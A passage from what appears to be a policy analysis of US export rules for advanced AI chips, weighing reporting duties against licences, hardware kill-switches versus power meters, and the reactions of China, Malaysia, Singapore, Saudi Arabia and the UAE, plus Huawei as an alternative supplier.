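Nvidia's denial concerned the chips it was selling at the time. One enforcement proposal would make future chips slow down when their digital licences expired. Those chips would contain a control much like the one Reber rejected, and buyers could no longer dismiss China's suspicion as unfounded. The supplier might intend to use the licence only against companies that stopped reporting, but it could also use it in a trade dispute or a war.

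For this reason, a supplier that wants reports checked should keep measurement separate from control. A meter on the power supply can record how much power a site draws without being able to stop a chip. The buyer could also test for hidden functions. If the supplier delivered ten supposedly identical meters, the buyer could choose five at random to take apart and install the rest. If all ten contained a hidden transmitter, the buyer would be certain to take apart a tampered meter, but if only one did, the chance would be 50%. The buyer's engineers would still have to recognise the transmitter.

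Separating the two weakens enforcement, because the supplier would have to rely on withholding later shipments or on fines. That may be acceptable for a duty meant mainly to inform officials, but less so if the supplier expects the buyer to stop reporting and keep training with the chips it already has.

### Answering to another government

Some governments object on principle. The Saudi company would answer to Washington for work it does in Saudi Arabia on chips it owns. China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In Brazil, Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, explains that the rule lets Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria, though it is not an embargo. The rule could affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal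 government plans to buy. An assurance between governments would meet part of the objection, though Washington would still decide whether to allow the sale.

### Do recipients object to reports or to licences?

Officials can use a licence requirement to delay or stop a sale, whereas a buyer under a reporting duty can carry on as long as it files its reports. Most public complaints have been about licences and limits on sales or, for the cloud rules, about losing foreign customers.

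Industry and American partners and allies protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS announced that it would not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster. Nvidia complained in January 2025 that the rule would give officials control over how American chips are designed and sold around the world. The European Commission objected that the rule would restrict sales to some EU member states. Neither complaint was about the certificates that large buyers would have had to send to BIS.

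Alper and Nellis reported in March 2026 that national security requirements had held up shipments of H200s to China and might lead China to give up the purchases. The published sale terms combine customer checks, which resemble a reporting duty, with a cap on shipments, so the delay doesn't show which term the Chinese side disliked, or whether it was waiting for a better offer.

The November 2026 rule caused the most disruption. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, says Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. An executive at a cloud provider complained that there was "no guidance on execution" and that nobody knew how to apply for a licence as the 90-day deadline approached. Some bankers reportedly stopped issuing about $500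 million in credit for a project by Aolani, a Singaporean cloud company that planned to lease computing power to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Malaysia has a lot to lose from a licence requirement. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. A property consultant in Johor, the main data-centre region, told Mustaffa that projects that depend heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money. A source in Shanghai who had managed a data-centre project in Malaysia said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-east Asia might never be built.

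China's response was the harshest. Its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry objected that Chinese companies were losing access to chips, and no change to a reporting form would address that.

Two of the affected governments, by contrast, seem willing to exchange information. One is Singapore, whose prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said it could help the United States check how companies use AI chips there (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore also wants "trusted access" to the chips for legitimate businesses, according to *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026). It may be offering to help with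 the checks partly in the hope of easier licensing.

Malaysia also wants information from the United States. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of the companies that import advanced Nvidia chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) quotes him asking how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce the rules without knowing who the importers were. The request is reasonable and would take the United States little effort to meet. If BIS collects monthly reports on chips going to Malaysia, it could share the relevant parts with the Malaysian authorities, who are better placed to visit the sites.

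These offers suggest that governments object less to sharing information than to needing permission to buy chips. But both governments were talking about smuggling and restricted users. Wong's offer to check how companies use chips could be extended to cover training, though neither government has agreed to report what companies train.

A buyer might prefer reporting to waiting for a licence, because the paperwork would cost very little by comparison. As a rough estimate, the 330 hours a year that BIS's 2024 questions might have taken would cost a company $66,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. If the Saudi site's $3 billion of computing equipment loses its value evenly over five years, each month it waits in a warehouse for a licence costs the company $50 million. The main drawback of reporting is the loss of secrecy.

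### Why some buyers accept

G42 and Humain accepted reporting requirements in return for their chips. In public, the Emirati side talked about partnership and did not mention the terms. In The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia*, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the approval reflects the confidence between the two governments. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, promised to match in the United States what the company builds at home, "maintaining symmetry and trust at every layer". The symmetry he promised is in investment and does not extend to American companies reporting to Abu Dhabi.

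Both companies also hope to buy far more chips. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimated in January 2026 that a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000 chips. G42 and its partners are building a site of that size, so the 35,000 approved chips would fill about 7% of it. Humain announced a plan to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in Saudi Arabia and the United States, about 17 times its approved number. Both therefore have much more to gain from a good record with BIS than from keeping one training run secret.

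A reporting duty was probably a minor concession compared with the commitments the buyers' governments had made. According to a document cited by Alper and Nellis, the United States had already required Saudi Arabia to give government assurances before it could buy advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Saudi Arabia had raised its pledge to $1 trillion.

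Malaysia is less enthusiastic about accepting American conditions. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that the country would accept American conditions on American companies, but not similar ones on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes Anwar as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its chip and electronics industries. Anwar said the condition required American companies to export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The BIS rule instead controls advanced chips on their way to Malaysia, so he may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks. In either case, he was accepting conditions on American investors that Malaysia depends on.

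Buyers would accept reporting requirements more easily if the terms were clear. The Middle East Institute wants the Commerce Department to publish the requirements for G42 and Humain so that other buyers know what they would have to do. It also wants a timetable for deliveries, because AI chips are most valuable for only a short time before the next generation arrives. It argues that published standards would encourage emerging markets to choose American technology over Chinese. Publishing the requirements would also let buyers check that a rival had not received easier terms.

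### Is there another supplier?

A buyer can refuse conditions more easily if it can get chips elsewhere. The main alternative is Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI chips, since AMD and Google are American, like Nvidia. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, a little less than a third of a GB300's speed. The Saudi company would need about 112,000 of them to match the speed of its 35,000 GB300s.

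Huawei might not have been able to supply that many. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Huawei has since planned to make far more, but Chinese developers want them too. Free Press Journal reports that China's leading AI laboratories still relied heavily on Nvidia in November 2026, particularly for the early stages of training, which need the most computation. If companies with strong political reasons to buy Chinese chips still prefer American ones, a Gulf developer has even less reason to switch just to avoid a report.

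However, Chinese chips may already be good enough to give leverage in negotiations to a government that wants a capable model in its own language but doesn't need to compete at the frontier. About 11,000 Ascend 910Cs could perform 2 × 10^25 operations, as many as were used to train GPT-4, in a little over two months. This assumes they also achieve 40% of their peak speed, which may be generous.

Choosing Huawei is also risky. BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using Ascend chips might be violating American export rules, because Huawei may have designed or made the chips with American technology. A buyer might also wonder whether Beijing would be any less willing than Washington to use its suppliers for leverage.

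Designing chips domestically would take years and might not free the buyer from the reporting duty either. Advanced chips usually come from TSMC, and American export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope for advanced chips. A Saudi-designed chip made in Taiwan could therefore need an American licence, and BIS could attach the same reporting duty to that licence.

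Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that selling to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology. By the same logic, each extra condition gives a buyer more reason to pay for an alternative. A government may favor an alternative even when it is worse, as China has shown. In the weeks after a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025, officials reportedly urged companies to avoid the company's H20 chip, although many developers wanted it.
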